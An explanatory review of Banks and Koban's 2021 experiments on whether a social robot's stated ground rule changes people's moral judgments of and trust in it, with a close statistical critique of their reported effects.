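# Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban on framing effects in judging robots' moral behavior

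## What did Banks and Koban ask, and how do people explain a robot's moral choices?

Social robots are machines that interact with people, for example by talking with them or keeping them company. Some researchers in human–robot interaction study moral judgment, that is, whether people see a robot's action as good or bad, hold the robot responsible for it, and trust the robot afterwards. Those judgments could depend on what people have heard about the robot. A journalist, a manufacturer, or the robot itself can explain why the robot acts as it does. In communication research, a frame is a way of presenting something that makes some of its aspects stand out over others.

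In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* (May 2021), Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban tested whether a robot's own account of the rule it follows changes how people judge its behavior, and found that it mostly does not. The paper reports three studies, two of them experiments. Banks and Koban discuss media and technology developers as well as robots, but the robot delivered the frame in both experiments, so the results apply to journalism or marketing only by inference.

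Banks and Koban are communication researchers. In 2021 Banks worked at Texas Tech University and Koban at the University of Vienna, and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded their paper. According to West Virginia University, Banks's previous employer, the same office had given her $730,000 over three years for the MARIA (Moral Agency in Robot-human InterActions) project, which planned 11 studies of how people respond to a full-size humanoid robot. Banks came to the subject from video games. Players sometimes blame their avatar for nasty things they do in a game, and she wondered what happens to this shift of responsibility when people cannot fully control the machine.

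Koban also worked on MARIA, at Texas Tech. He has worked at the University of Vienna since September 2020 and now mainly studies online hate. Banks moved to Syracuse University in fall 2022. According to the university's *The Rise of AI Companionship*, she is an associate professor there and has held an endowed professorship since 2024. Much of the 2026 work that Syracuse lists for her is about AI companions.

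### Frames and explanations

No message can depict a situation completely, so its maker has to select what to include. Framing theory is about the effects of that selection. The political communication scholar Robert Entman says a frame promotes a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral verdict or a remedy. Banks and Koban open with the example of Flippy, a burger-grilling robot that US restaurants were about to test in 2020. Some news stories presented Flippy as a help against the pandemic and a gain for food safety, while others were about the future of kitchen jobs. These are produced frames, which the maker of a message puts into it.

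People also interpret new information through what Entman called "mentally stored clusters of ideas," which Banks and Koban call individual frames. They follow another communication scholar, Dietram Scheufele, in dividing these frames into long-term, general outlooks and short-term views of a specific issue. A person who meets a robot might hold a general view of what counts as moral behavior in any agent and a narrower view about robots, or about that particular robot.

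Produced frames contribute to individual frames over time. When few people have encountered a technology in person, nearly everything they know about it may come from news, films and advertising. But audiences can also resist a produced frame that does not fit what they already think, and the sociologist Erving Goffman held that people "actively project their frames of reference" onto what they encounter. For this reason, Banks and Koban wanted their 2021 project to start by finding out how people explain a robot's behavior unprompted, and then to build produced frames from those explanations. In their view, earlier researchers had mostly either tested frames they assumed mattered or catalogued media frames that the public may never have adopted.

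Banks and Koban also had a practical motive. Advocates of explainable AI hold that people should be able to understand why an AI system does what it does, but they disagree about what kind of explanation is best. A mechanistic explanation describes the technical process, such as how a robot's sensors capture patterns of light and calculate differences in color and contrast. An anthropomorphic explanation uses human terms, so that the robot "sees" with an "eye". Mechanistic explanations are more transparent but may make the robot harder to accept. Anthropomorphic explanations are easier to follow but only roughly true. Banks and Koban hoped to find explanations between the two.

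Banks and Koban posed three research questions: which individual frames people invoke when they explain a social robot's behavior, whether and how explanatory frames influence moral judgments of a robot, and whether and how they influence trust in it. They addressed the first question in Study 1 and tested the other two in Study 2, using video, and Study 3, with a robot in the room.

### Study 1

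The participants were 348 US adults from Qualtrics Panels, a commercial survey service, with roughly even splits by sex, education and political ideology. They were between 18 and 84 years old, with an average age of 47. Each watched either a robot or a young white woman, both called Ray.

The robot was a RoboThespian, a humanoid made by Engineered Arts, with the "Pris" face and the "Heather" voice. The researchers presented it as female and called it "she" to match the woman, who had trained to speak in a similar cadence and tone.

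Banks and Koban based the videos on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into separate domains. Each of the six domains (care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty) had its own dilemma. In the authority dilemma, a police officer orders Ray back from a crossing with no cars in sight, and in the loyalty dilemma, Ray overhears people speaking badly of Americans. A seventh dilemma, about how to drink a cup of coffee in a café while everyone stares, concerned manners rather than morals. Every dilemma had two versions, one in which Ray upholds the foundation (or the norm of politeness) and one in which Ray violates it, which makes 14 videos for each agent. To avoid tiring participants, the survey showed each of them only four videos, picked at random. After each one, participants typed an answer to the question "Why do you think Ray would behave in that way?", and these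 answers are the study's data.

In the fairness dilemma, Ray has a job that requires specialized knowledge, and employees must take a test every year. After a break, Ray finds the test answers on her desk, with a promise that there will be no punishment for using them. In the upholding version, Ray throws the answers away, explaining that cheating is not right and that someone who cannot prove herself fairly does not deserve the job. In the violating version, Ray takes the answers and studies them, on the grounds that cheating is fine and that trickery would save her job. Participants who watched the violating version might type three different kinds of explanation: that Ray wants to stay employed, that Ray is dishonest, or that using the answers is sensible if nobody will punish it.

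Banks sorted the answers by thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads through the material and builds categories from recurring themes. Themes had to meet two criteria set in advance. The first was at least 130 mentions. This was a tenth of the 1,392 viewings (348 people each watched four videos), or 139, lowered to allow for replies that did not answer the question. The second was that a theme apply to both humans and robots, across many kinds of behavior. Banks and Koban considered arranging the themes by the agent's beliefs, capacities or emotions, among other schemes, but settled on five "ground rules", their term for principles against which an agent weighs its possible actions.

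| Ground rule | Mentions | The agent acts in order to | Opposite answers that the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 410 | protect or advance its own state, status or experience | setting itself back |
| Good | 320 | do what is inherently right or decent | being bad or indecent |
| Others | 158 | help other people or promote mutual understanding | harming others |
| Logical | 150 | do what makes sense, for example by avoiding costs | disregarding logic |
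| Normal | 133 | comply with norms, laws or expectations | being rebellious or antisocial |

Self and Good make up 730 of the 1,171 mentions, or 62%. Self, the most mentioned category, covers self-preservation and social climbing, but also keeping up a moral identity and becoming a better person. If someone thought that Ray refused to cheat in order to stay an honest person, that explanation could have been counted under Self, so the category's lead does not mean that people saw Ray as selfish.

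Normal passed the cutoff by three mentions. If the cutoff had stayed at a tenth of all viewings, Normal would have missed it and there would be four ground rules. The cutoff is no more arbitrary than most, but Normal is still a much less secure finding than Self or Good. This matters because the one effect on responsibility in the later experiments involves Normal.

### What the rules are frames for

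Banks and Koban pooled explanations of the robot with explanations of the woman. They say they did this because people may use what they know about humans as a starting point for making sense of machines, and because a scheme that fits both agents would be useful for comparing them later. They write that comparing the two in Study 1 was outside the scope of the project.

Other research partly supports the first reason. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) cites work in which people interpreted robots through beliefs, desires and intentions, much as they interpret one another. But people can use the same vocabulary for both agents and still use different parts of it for each. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most anthropomorphic explanations people gave for a robot's behavior were about what it perceived, wanted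 or thought, and very few were about what it felt or chose. The rule Others draws partly on feelings toward other people, but the pooled count doesn't show how many of its 158 mentions came from participants who had watched the woman. The counts for the other four rules have the same limitation.

Another drawback of requiring every theme to fit both agents is that programming has no category of its own. The most obvious explanation for a robot's behavior, and one that applies to no human, is that somebody programmed it to act that way. Banks and Koban themselves list programming among the main terms in which people understand social robots. Their scheme places it under Good, which includes "innate or programmed" beliefs and traits, and Logical, which includes programmed intelligence.

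That mixes two kinds of explanation that the psychologist Bertram Malle keeps apart. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) sets out his model. A reason explanation names the beliefs, desires or values on which the agent acted, such as "Ray thinks cheating is wrong." A causal history explanation names what lay behind those reasons, such as "Engineers gave Ray a sense of honesty," and it can make the agent look less rational and less in control. Both could count toward Good, but they suggest different answers about who is responsible for the act, and responsibility is one of the things the later experiments measure.

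Answers that Ray is ethical and answers that Ray is unethical went into the same category, on the view that both explain behavior by the same mechanism. This is defensible if the aim is to learn which considerations people use, but it changes how to interpret the results. Half of the 14 videos showed a violation, so many of the 320 mentions of Good may come from people who thought Ray was bad. The count shows how often people explained an act by the agent's goodness or lack of it, not how often they believed that the agent follows a rule of doing good.

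The most awkward feature of the design is that Ray gave a reason for the behavior in every video, before participants were asked to explain it. A participant who writes that Ray cheated to save her job is repeating what Ray just said, so the answer may reveal little about the ideas the participant already had. In the study's terms, a produced frame came first and may have shaped the individual frames that the researchers wanted to observe.

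Normal is the rule most likely to have made the list because participants repeated the script. In the polite version of the coffee dilemma, Ray takes small sips because that is the only normal way to do it. In the other, Ray drinks from the stirring spoon, which is abnormal but what Ray prefers. The 1,392 viewings were spread at random over 14 scripts, so about 200 would have been of one of the two coffee videos. If as few as four of the 133 mentions of Normal merely echoed those lines, the rule would not have made the list without them.

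The answers also may not show frames at all, if a frame is an idea that a person carries from one situation to the next. A participant with a settled view of Ray should have given the same kind of explanation for several videos. Each person answered four times, so the data could be used to check this, but the five totals combine everyone's answers. Those totals are also consistent with people making up a new explanation for each scene.

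So "frames for robots" is too strong a name for the five rules. When Banks and Koban describe the design, they speak of frames that may apply to "social actors, broadly", but in their conclusion they call the same rules frames for explaining robot behavior. The pooled data support the earlier wording. This may not matter much for the experiments, since a rule that Ray states aloud only has to make sense to the listener. But the merging of opposites does carry over into the experiments, because their scripts use only the positive end of each rule. A Study 1 participant who attributed the cheating to bad character therefore helped to establish a frame in which Ray declares that she does whatever is good.

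## Does a robot's stated rule change how people judge its actions?

In Studies 2 and 3, Ray stated one of the five ground rules and then told participants how she had acted in seven situations. Everyone heard about the same seven actions. If a stated rule works as a frame, people who heard different rules should judge those actions differently.

### How the experiments worked

For Study 2, Banks and Koban recruited 410 US adults through Qualtrics Panels, with an average age of 46. They took part online and saw the robot, Ray, only on video. After a short introduction, each participant watched one of five videos, assigned at random, in which Ray answers a question about whether she has a guiding principle or worldview. In every video, she starts by saying that she doesn't exactly have a worldview but does have a primary rule for interacting with people.

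In all five scripts, Ray states the rule, defines it, explains what it usually and sometimes means, and then restates it. In the Others version, her rule is to do whatever helps others. This usually means protecting people from harm or disadvantage, and sometimes means trying to understand them better or promoting harmony among them. In the Normal version, her rule is to do whatever is normal, meaning what society expects or requires. She usually conforms to what people do in civilized society, and sometimes keeps herself from doing what she would like to do.

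Every group heard Ray state a rule, so the experiments can show whether the choice of rule affects people's judgments, but not whether stating a rule at all does. If all five rules made Ray seem more principled to the same degree, the groups would still give the same ratings.

Participants then watched seven videos of about 40 seconds each, in random order, on the same seven topics as in Study 1.

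| Scenario | What Ray did | Average goodness rating, Study 2 | Average goodness rating, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harmed someone to protect friends | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Fairness | Cheated at trivia to draw level with a cheating competitor | 3.80 | 3.19 |
| Authority | Defied one boss out of respect for another | 4.45 | 4.24 |
| Loyalty | Broke a promise to one "sibling" to keep a promise to another | 4.52 | 4.60 |
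| Purity | Altered her internal workings to avoid altering her outer shape | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Liberty | Freed a child from a bully's trap and put the bully in it | 4.82 | 3.76 |
| Manners | Stood properly in line but hummed annoyingly | 4.80 | 5.39 |

These scenarios are morally ambiguous because Ray both upholds and violates the same foundation (or, in the last one, norms of politeness). Banks had already found that people's ratings of a robot follow whether it upholds or violates a foundation, so clear-cut scenarios like those in Study 1 would not have worked. If Ray just hurts someone, most people will call that bad whatever rule she has stated, but when her action is ambiguous, the rule can affect their judgment. Three moral psychology scholars reviewed the draft scenarios, checking among other things that the good and bad parts were about equally serious.

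The scenarios seem to have been ambiguous, as intended. All the averages in Study 2 were within a point of 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, and people disagreed widely. The standard deviation for the care scenario was 1.96, close to the 2.0 that an even spread of answers across the scale would produce.

After each video, participants rated goodness and responsibility from 1 to 7. Banks and Koban measured these separately because thinking an action is bad is different from blaming someone for it. At the end, they measured trust with a 16-item questionnaire on how trustworthy Ray seemed, questions about how close people would be comfortable getting to her (physically, in a relationship and in conversation), and a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted her.

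Study 3 repeated the procedure with the robot in the same room as the participants, because earlier research had found that people judge robots differently in person than on video. Students came to a laboratory at a university in West Texas in groups of up to six. They sat facing Ray, separated from one another by black dividers, while a moderator asked her the questions. COVID-19 restrictions ended the study after 76 students took part. Their average age was 21, two-thirds were women, and more than half were majoring in media or communication.

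### Overall results

Banks and Koban used three kinds of test on the ratings. A multivariate test takes several ratings together, such as all seven goodness ratings, and checks whether the five groups differ on any of them or on some combination. Its result, Wilks' lambda, is 1 when the groups have identical averages and falls as the averages differ more. A univariate test covers a single rating, and its result, F, compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. Neither test identifies which groups differ, so researchers follow up with post hoc tests, which compare the groups two at a time. Banks and Koban used Tukey's test, which requires a wider gap than an ordinary comparison of two groups to keep the risk of any false positive across the ten possible pairs at 5%.

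Each test has a p value, the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the rule had no effect. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. All the analyses except the one for the yes-or-no trust question adjusted for frame match and for participants' experience with robots, attitudes to technology and first impression of Ray.

| Outcome | Study 2 (410 adults, video) | Study 3 (76 students, copresent robot) |
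|---|---|---|
| Goodness ratings together | lambda = 0.909, p = 0.103 | lambda = 0.856, p = 0.637 |
| Responsibility ratings together | lambda = 0.937, p = 0.599 | lambda = 0.605, p = 0.358 |
| Trustworthiness | F = 0.79, p = 0.531 | lambda = 0.836, p = 0.183 |
| Preferred distance | lambda = 0.975, p = 0.616 | lambda = 0.866, p = 0.698 |
| Trusts Ray, yes or no | chi-square = 5.99, p = 0.200 | chi-square = 5.87, p = 0.209 |

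None of these results is significant. In Study 2, the rule accounted for 0.8% of the variance in people's answers about trustworthiness. About 59% of participants in Study 2 and 62% in Study 3 said they trusted Ray.

In Study 3, the combined goodness test covers only the care, fairness and authority scenarios because ratings of the other four were mostly too weakly related to analyze together. Banks and Koban tested those four separately and found no effect there either. With seven ratings and only 76 people, chance alone would produce a lambda of about 0.63, so the 0.605 for responsibility is not unusually low.

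### Two exceptions

The rule did make a significant difference to two individual ratings, one in each study. In Study 2, it affected how good people thought it was to harm someone to protect friends (F = 4.43, p = 0.002, 4.3% of the variance). People who had heard the Others rule rated this 3.30 on average, compared with 4.29 for Self and 4.30 for Logical. Good and Normal were in between. The Others rule could explain a higher rating as easily as a lower one. A robot that promises to help others and then hurts someone might seem hypocritical, but Ray was also protecting her friends, which the Others script describes her as usually doing.

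In Study 3, the rule affected how responsible students thought Ray was for her action in the liberty scenario (F = 2.88, p = 0.030, 15.4% of the variance). The average rating was 4.00 under Normal and between 5.07 and 5.71 under the other rules. Banks and Koban had not predicted this. They suggest that students who had just heard about normality took a mental shortcut and read the action as normal, and so as morally reasonable. They think this may have happened in only one scenario and one study because the students shared a room and West Texas has a high regard for rugged individualism, which may have given them a common idea of what is normal where liberty is at stake. The explanation fits poorly with the goodness ratings, since students in the Normal group rated the action about as good as everyone else did (3.79, against an overall average of 3.76).

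For both exceptions, the care and liberty scenarios, Tukey's test found no significant difference between any two rules. In the care scenario, Banks and Koban took this to mean that the rules have no effect on moral judgments, but in the liberty scenario they interpreted the difference anyway because the sample was small and the effect large. They included the liberty effect in the abstract and conclusion but left out the care effect, which had a much lower p value.

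The two significant results may both be due to chance. Seven scenarios, two ratings and two studies make 28 univariate tests. If the rules had no effect, 28 tests at the 5% level would still produce 1.4 significant results on average. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, explain how to calculate the risk of at least one false positive. For 28 independent tests, it is 1 − 0.95<sup>28</sup>, or 76%. The real risk here is probably somewhat lower, because people who rated one of Ray's actions highly tended to rate others highly too.

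Cramer and colleagues describe one way to address this problem, which is to run individual tests only if an overall test is significant. Neither exception meets that standard, since the corresponding multivariate tests had p values of 0.103 and 0.358. Banks and Koban ran the individual tests anyway because people may judge different moral domains differently. That is a fair reason to look, but they had no hypothesis about which domain a rule would affect. *To adjust or not to adjust?*, an article on statistical choices in sport science, says that statisticians developed corrections for multiple testing to handle this kind of open search.

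The sequential Bonferroni procedure, which Cramer and colleagues also explain, is one such correction. It requires the lowest of the 28 p values to be below 0.05/28, or 0.0018, and the next lowest to be below 0.05/27. The F for the care scenario corresponds to a p value of about 0.0016, which just passes, but only because of the adjustment for people's attitudes and experience. The unadjusted averages give a p value of about 0.006, assuming groups of equal size. The liberty result, at 0.030, is well above the threshold.

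### How solid is the liberty effect?

The large size of the liberty effect is weak evidence that it is real. With 76 participants and this many adjustments, a rule has to account for about 14% of the variance before a univariate test becomes significant. *A Step-by-step Statistical Decision Framework for a Gender-inclusive Approach* lists the usual benchmarks as 1% for a small effect, 6% for a medium one and 14% for a large one, so any significant univariate result in Study 3 was bound to look large. Averages in small studies vary more by chance, so a large and significant effect may overstate the true one, a problem Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) warn human–robot interaction researchers about in *Have I Got the Power?* Study 2 had more than five times as many participants and found no effect on responsibility in any scenario.

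Another reason for doubt is that Banks and Koban assigned rules to whole sessions, since everyone in a session heard the same robot, but analyzed the students as 76 separate cases. Chaplin and Dwan (2023) explain in *Cluster‐randomized controlled trials* why this is an error. People in the same group tend to respond alike, for instance because something about the session affected them all. Six of them then provide less information than six people who took part separately, and an analysis that ignores this produces p values that are too low. The mistake is common even in medicine. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that 64 of 99 trials risked too many false positives because of how they handled groups.

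Chaplin and Dwan correct for similarity within groups by dividing the sample size by 1 + (M − 1) × ICC, where M is the average group size and the ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, measures that similarity. The averages in Study 3 are consistent with 14 students hearing each of four rules and 20 hearing Good. Sessions held up to six students, so the 14 who heard Normal may have come from as few as three sessions. If sessions held about five students, an ICC of only 0.04 would be enough to make the liberty result nonsignificant. The dividers may have kept the ICC below that, but the paper does not report it.

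### How solid is the care effect?

The care effect has slightly more support. In Study 3, students who had heard the Others rule again gave the action the lowest average rating, 3.36, compared with 3.85 to 4.14 under the other rules. The differences were not significant, though, and if the rules made no difference, the same one of the five would still come last again one time in five.

The published numbers also have a problem. For the care scenario in Study 2, Banks and Koban report an F of 4.43 but no Tukey p value below 0.224. An F test and Tukey's test can disagree. In *Logical contradictions in the One-way ANOVA and Tukey-Kramer multiple comparisons tests*, Gurvich and Naumova (2021) generated a sample of three groups in which the F test was significant (p = 0.048) but the lowest Tukey p value was 0.060. The gap in Study 2 is much larger, from 0.002 for the F test to 0.224 for the lowest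 Tukey p value.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how far apart they are. Tukey's test depends on the gap between the highest and lowest averages, measured in standard errors. For a given F and five equal groups, that gap is smallest when two groups share one average and the other three share another. With an F of 4.43, the smallest gap is √(4 × 4.43 / 1.2), or about 3.84 standard errors, which corresponds to a Tukey p value of about 0.05. Any wider gap gives a lower p value. The unadjusted averages for Others and Logical, which are one point apart, give a p value of about 0.01.

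So if the groups were of near-equal size, as random assignment of 410 people would normally make them, at least one pair of rules should have come out at about 0.05 or lower. The post hoc tests were on averages adjusted for attitudes and experience, but so was the F test, and only a strong imbalance between the groups could explain the mismatch. One of the two figures may simply be wrong. The data are public, so another researcher could find out by rerunning the analysis. If the F is right, there probably was a significant difference between Others and at least one other rule, and the statement that no two rules differed is mistaken. (The liberty figures, an F of 2.88 and a lowest Tukey p value of 0.070, are compatible.)

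### What the null results can exclude

A nonsignificant result is evidence only against effects that the study would probably have detected. With five groups, a univariate test had an 80% chance, the usual target for statistical power, of detecting an effect that explained roughly 3% of the variance in Study 2 and about 14% in Study 3. *Robotic gaze and human views*, another robot experiment with five groups, put the required number of participants at 200 for a medium effect and 80 for a large one. Study 2 had twice the number needed for a medium effect, while Study 3 had slightly fewer than the number needed for a large one.

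If one rule changed how good an action seems and the other four made no difference, Study 2 would probably have detected a change of about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. In Study 3 the change would have had to be about 1.5 points, which is more than most people would expect from a few sentences about a robot's principles. Study 2 is therefore reasonable evidence that, on video, the choice among these five rules does not shift judgments by a point or more in most scenarios. Study 3 adds little to that evidence, and it can't show whether a rule has more influence when the robot stating it is present in person than when it is on video.

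Even Study 2 could have missed smaller effects. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 1% of the variance, or a change of about 0.4 points. The Others rule had the lowest average in five of the seven scenarios, including care. Its average across all seven was 4.15, compared with 4.44 to 4.55 for the other rules, a gap too small for Study 2 to confirm or rule out. The gap did not recur in Study 3, where Good and Normal had lower averages than Others.

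## Why did the stated rules have so little effect?

Banks and Koban offer several explanations. Ray's message may have been too weak, or its effect may have worn off over the seven scenarios. People may not have accepted a robot as an authority on itself, or their own ideas about robots may have outweighed what Ray told them. The few significant results may be due to chance. The two experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but they and two other papers about Ray provide some evidence on each.

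### A brief message

Banks and Koban call Ray's statement a prime, meaning a short message that brings certain ideas to mind. Participants heard it once, in a few sentences, from a robot that was new to nearly all of them, whereas their individual frames had formed over years. The ground rules may also have been poorly suited to priming, since Study 1 did not test whether hearing a rule beforehand would influence anyone.

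But Banks found in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024) that even shorter messages changed how people rated Ray. The "moral mind heuristic" is a possible shortcut in which people judge a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness together when they first meet it. In the first of three studies, 422 US residents read one line about Ray, then watched it introduce itself on video. The line affirmed or denied a single attribute (for example, "NO AUTHENTIC INTELLIGENCE"). Affirming lines led to higher ratings than denying ones, and the difference accounted for 9.6% of the variance.

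Brevity alone probably doesn't explain why the ground rules had so little effect. In 2024, Banks compared opposite claims, whereas all five rules present Ray as an agent with a principle. The 2024 line also came close to supplying the answer, since people read that a robot has no intelligence and then rated the statement "Ray has a mind." In the framing experiments, they had to work out for themselves what a rule implied about an ambiguous act. Two people who hear the same rule can reach opposite conclusions, and their ratings then cancel out in the group's average.

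A less direct message had much less effect. In the second 2024 study, 400 people first evaluated a magazine cover, supposedly as a separate task. Half saw a fake *Popular Science* cover that Banks had created, with a headline about robots "so good + decent", and the others saw a fashion cover. Everyone then watched either the robot or a woman and rated the one they saw on mind, morality and trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The robot averaged 2.83 after the fashion cover and 2.99 after the robot cover, while the woman averaged 5.68 and 5.33. The significant result was the narrower gap between the two (p = 0.032), and about two-thirds of the narrowing came from the lower ratings of the woman.

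When Banks repeated this in person with 42 students, the cover made no difference. The average, for robot and woman together, was 3.49 without the robot cover and 3.50 with it (p = 0.98). The ratings of the robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness were also no longer correlated, so the students did not seem to be using the shortcut. Banks suggests that the students may have differed from the online participants (two-thirds were majoring in information science), that a black-and-white printout may have been too dull, or that the hiss of the robot's air-driven muscles and its darting eyes distracted people. These explanations are all possible, but 42 people are far too few to detect a change of 0.16 points, so the result is very weak evidence that a robot's presence overrides a prime.

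### Seven scenarios in a row

Banks and Koban also suggest that the rule had an early effect that faded as participants rated more scenarios. They report "partial support" for this from exploratory analyses of the first scenario each participant rated. These first ratings are a good place to look because the scenarios came in random order and the first rating came soonest after the rule. But each person gave only one, and in Study 2 they were spread over seven scenarios and five rules, which leaves about 12 people for each combination.

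If the effect did fade, it faded quickly, since the seven videos together last less than five minutes. A robot would then have to repeat its explanation constantly for it to be of any use. Banks and Koban ask how often a robot should state its rule, and they add that it may have to behave in ways that visibly fit the rule. Ray could not do that, because her seven stories were the same whatever rule she had stated.

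The long series may also have led people to put in less effort. Banks and Koban suggest that participants replaced a hard moral question with an easy, middling answer, which would explain why the averages are near the middle of the scale. The wide spread of answers in Study 2 is evidence against this, since answers would have clustered around 4 if people had chosen it to save effort.

### Ray as a source

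Banks and Koban had the robot, Ray, deliver the frame partly because research they cite suggests that individuals usually frame things more effectively than media do. In their discussion, they consider whether Ray instead lacked credibility as a source on her own behavior because people think of the programmer behind a robot.

Neither experiment measured whether people believed the rule. The nearest measure is the trustworthiness questionnaire, which includes words such as "honest". Its average in Study 2 was 4.91 out of 7, which doesn't suggest general disbelief. But people can find a robot fairly trustworthy and still doubt that it has bosses, siblings or a worldview. Research on overly generous offers suggests that plausibility can matter. When a human or robot makes such an offer without explaining it well enough, people imagine "phantom costs", meaning bad intentions and risks. In earlier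 experiments, the human or robot offered a cookie and $2, and explained that they had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (2026), considered that story implausible for a robot. They repeated the experiment and concluded that plausible explanations make people imagine fewer phantom costs.

Researchers could test the credibility explanation directly by varying who states the rule, for example Ray in one group and an engineer in another. Without that comparison, the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

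### Frame match

The explanation closest to framing theory is that people's individual frames outweighed the produced frame. To see whether participants had taken up Ray's rule, Banks and Koban asked them which of the five rules best matched how she makes decisions. Picking the rule Ray had stated counted as a frame match, which guessing would produce 20% of the time. In Study 2, the question came right after the video with the rule, and 271 of 410 people (66%) matched, though only about half did for the Good and Normal rules. In Study 3, the question came at the end, and 39 of 76 students (51%) matched.

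The lower figure in Study 3 is weak evidence about the effect of having the robot physically present, because the timing and the participants also differed. By the end of the session, the students had heard Ray describe harming someone, cheating and breaking a promise. A student who had heard her say that she does whatever helps others could reasonably have concluded that she actually follows some other rule.

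Banks and Koban argue that a mismatch does not mean the experiment failed. Someone who believes it is good to act normally may hear the Normal rule and call it Good. That may be true of some participants, but people in Study 2 answered moments after Ray had named her rule, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether they reinterpreted the rule, didn't believe it or weren't listening.

Frame match did not predict moral judgments in either study (p values from 0.144 to 0.412). But frame match is the wrong variable for testing whether individual frames drive the judgments, so this result is weak evidence against that idea. If Ray stated the Others rule, someone who thinks she is selfish and someone who thinks she is logical both count as mismatched, although they may judge her very differently. A better test would group people by the rule they believe Ray follows, but the article does not report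 that comparison.

Mismatches can also hide an effect. The smallest change in a group's average rating that Study 2 would probably have detected was about 0.7 points. If a rule influenced only the 66% who matched, their ratings would have had to change by about 1.1 points to move the average that much.

The 66% figure may also be wrong. Banks and Koban report an average age of 48.50 for matched participants and 44.04 for mismatched ones. If 66% matched, the average age of the whole sample would be 46.99, but the reported average is 45.90. This calculation is not in the paper. The reported ages imply that about 42% matched, and the technophobia scores for the same two groups imply about 41%. If so, more than half of the participants did not pick the rule they had just heard, and the match rate was lower in Study 2 than in Study 3. Alternatively, the participants may have been sorted differently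 for the averages. The deposited data would show which explanation is correct.

### Assigned and perceived interactions

Another experiment with Ray also found that people's judgments were related to their own reading of the situation, but mostly not to the condition they were assigned. In *Forms and Frames*, Banks, Koban and Chauveau (2021) had 117 students spend five minutes with the robot, which an assistant controlled from a hidden room. They randomly assigned each student to chat with Ray about triangular things in everyday life (a social interaction), look for hidden triangles in photographs with her (a task), or steer triangles through a puzzle game with her (play).

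The assigned form made no significant difference to how students rated Ray's mind or morality, but it did affect how close they were willing to be to her. Comfort with physical closeness averaged 4.16 after the task and 4.08 after the game, but 3.40 after the conversation. A lower number means more distance on this scale, whereas a higher number does in the framing paper.

Banks and colleagues also asked the students whether the session had been most like having a conversation, completing a task or playing a game. Many answers did not match the assigned form, with 66 students choosing a task, 31 a game and only 20 a conversation. Ratings of Ray's moral trustworthiness differed between these groups, averaging 5.08 for conversation, 4.50 for game and 4.02 for task (p < 0.001). According to the abstract, perceived play fostered moral trust, but the students who perceived a conversation gave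 the highest ratings.

The study does not establish that seeing an interaction as social makes people trust a robot, because students were randomly assigned an activity but formed their own perceptions of it. A student who found Ray sincere may have described the session as a conversation for that reason, and an outgoing student may be more inclined both to trust Ray and to feel that they had a chat. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against sorting participants by something measured after the treatment. Doing so undoes the comparability that random assignment creates, and the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. A survey error also meant that the first 44 students saw only two of the three sets of questions, and Banks and colleagues call for a replication.

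The same warning applies to frame match. Banks and Koban adjusted their group comparisons for it, even though participants answered the frame-match question after hearing the rule, and the rule affected how many of them matched. Montgomery and colleagues found the same or a closely related practice in 46.7% of the experimental articles that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. The adjustment probably did not create the null results here, because most of the unadjusted averages are also close together, and the yes-or-no trust question, which involved no adjustment, showed no effect either.

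### Do technophobic people resist the robot's frame?

Banks and Koban consider this perhaps their most important finding. In their account, people who are uneasy about technology feel reactance, which is resistance to a message they feel is being pressed on them, when they share a room with a robot. They keep their distance and replace the robot's frame with their own.

Neither study linked mismatch to both technophobia and preferred distance from the robot. In Study 2, mismatched participants scored higher on technophobia, averaging 3.24 out of 7 compared with 2.92 (p = 0.039), but frame match did not significantly predict distance (p = 0.067). In Study 3, mismatched students preferred more physical distance from Ray, averaging 2.51 compared with 1.79 on a six-point scale, but Banks and Koban report no technophobia link. They write that both links appeared only with the copresent robot,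 but the technophobia link they report comes from Study 2, which used video.

The technophobia link is also small. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of a match by 0.86, which would lower a 66% chance of matching to about 63%. Inattention could produce a link of this size. People who answer at random will usually pick the wrong rule and tend to score around 4 on technophobia, well above the average. The difference could be explained if three in ten of the mismatched participants answered this way.

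The figures reported for the distance result are inconsistent. Banks and Koban give an F of 10.37, a p value of 0.016 and an effect size of 0.089, or 8.9% of the variance. With their sample, an F of 10.37 would mean a p value of about 0.002 and an effect size of 0.14. An F of about 6.2 fits the other two figures, so the F is probably the mistake. (A value of 10.37 would be about right for the sum of squares, which statistical software often prints in the same row.) The deposited data would show which figure is correct. The result is not strong in any case. Banks and Koban tested frame match against four sets of outcomes in each study, and only this one was significant, with an overall p value of 0.042. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

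Even if matched and mismatched students did differ in preferred distance, technophobia is an unlikely explanation, because the analysis already adjusted for it. The students were also less technophobic than the Study 2 participants (averaging 2.38, compared with 3.11), yet about half of them were mismatched. They answered the questions about distance and Ray's rule after hearing all seven stories, so some may have both rejected her account of herself and wanted to sit farther away because they disliked what she did.

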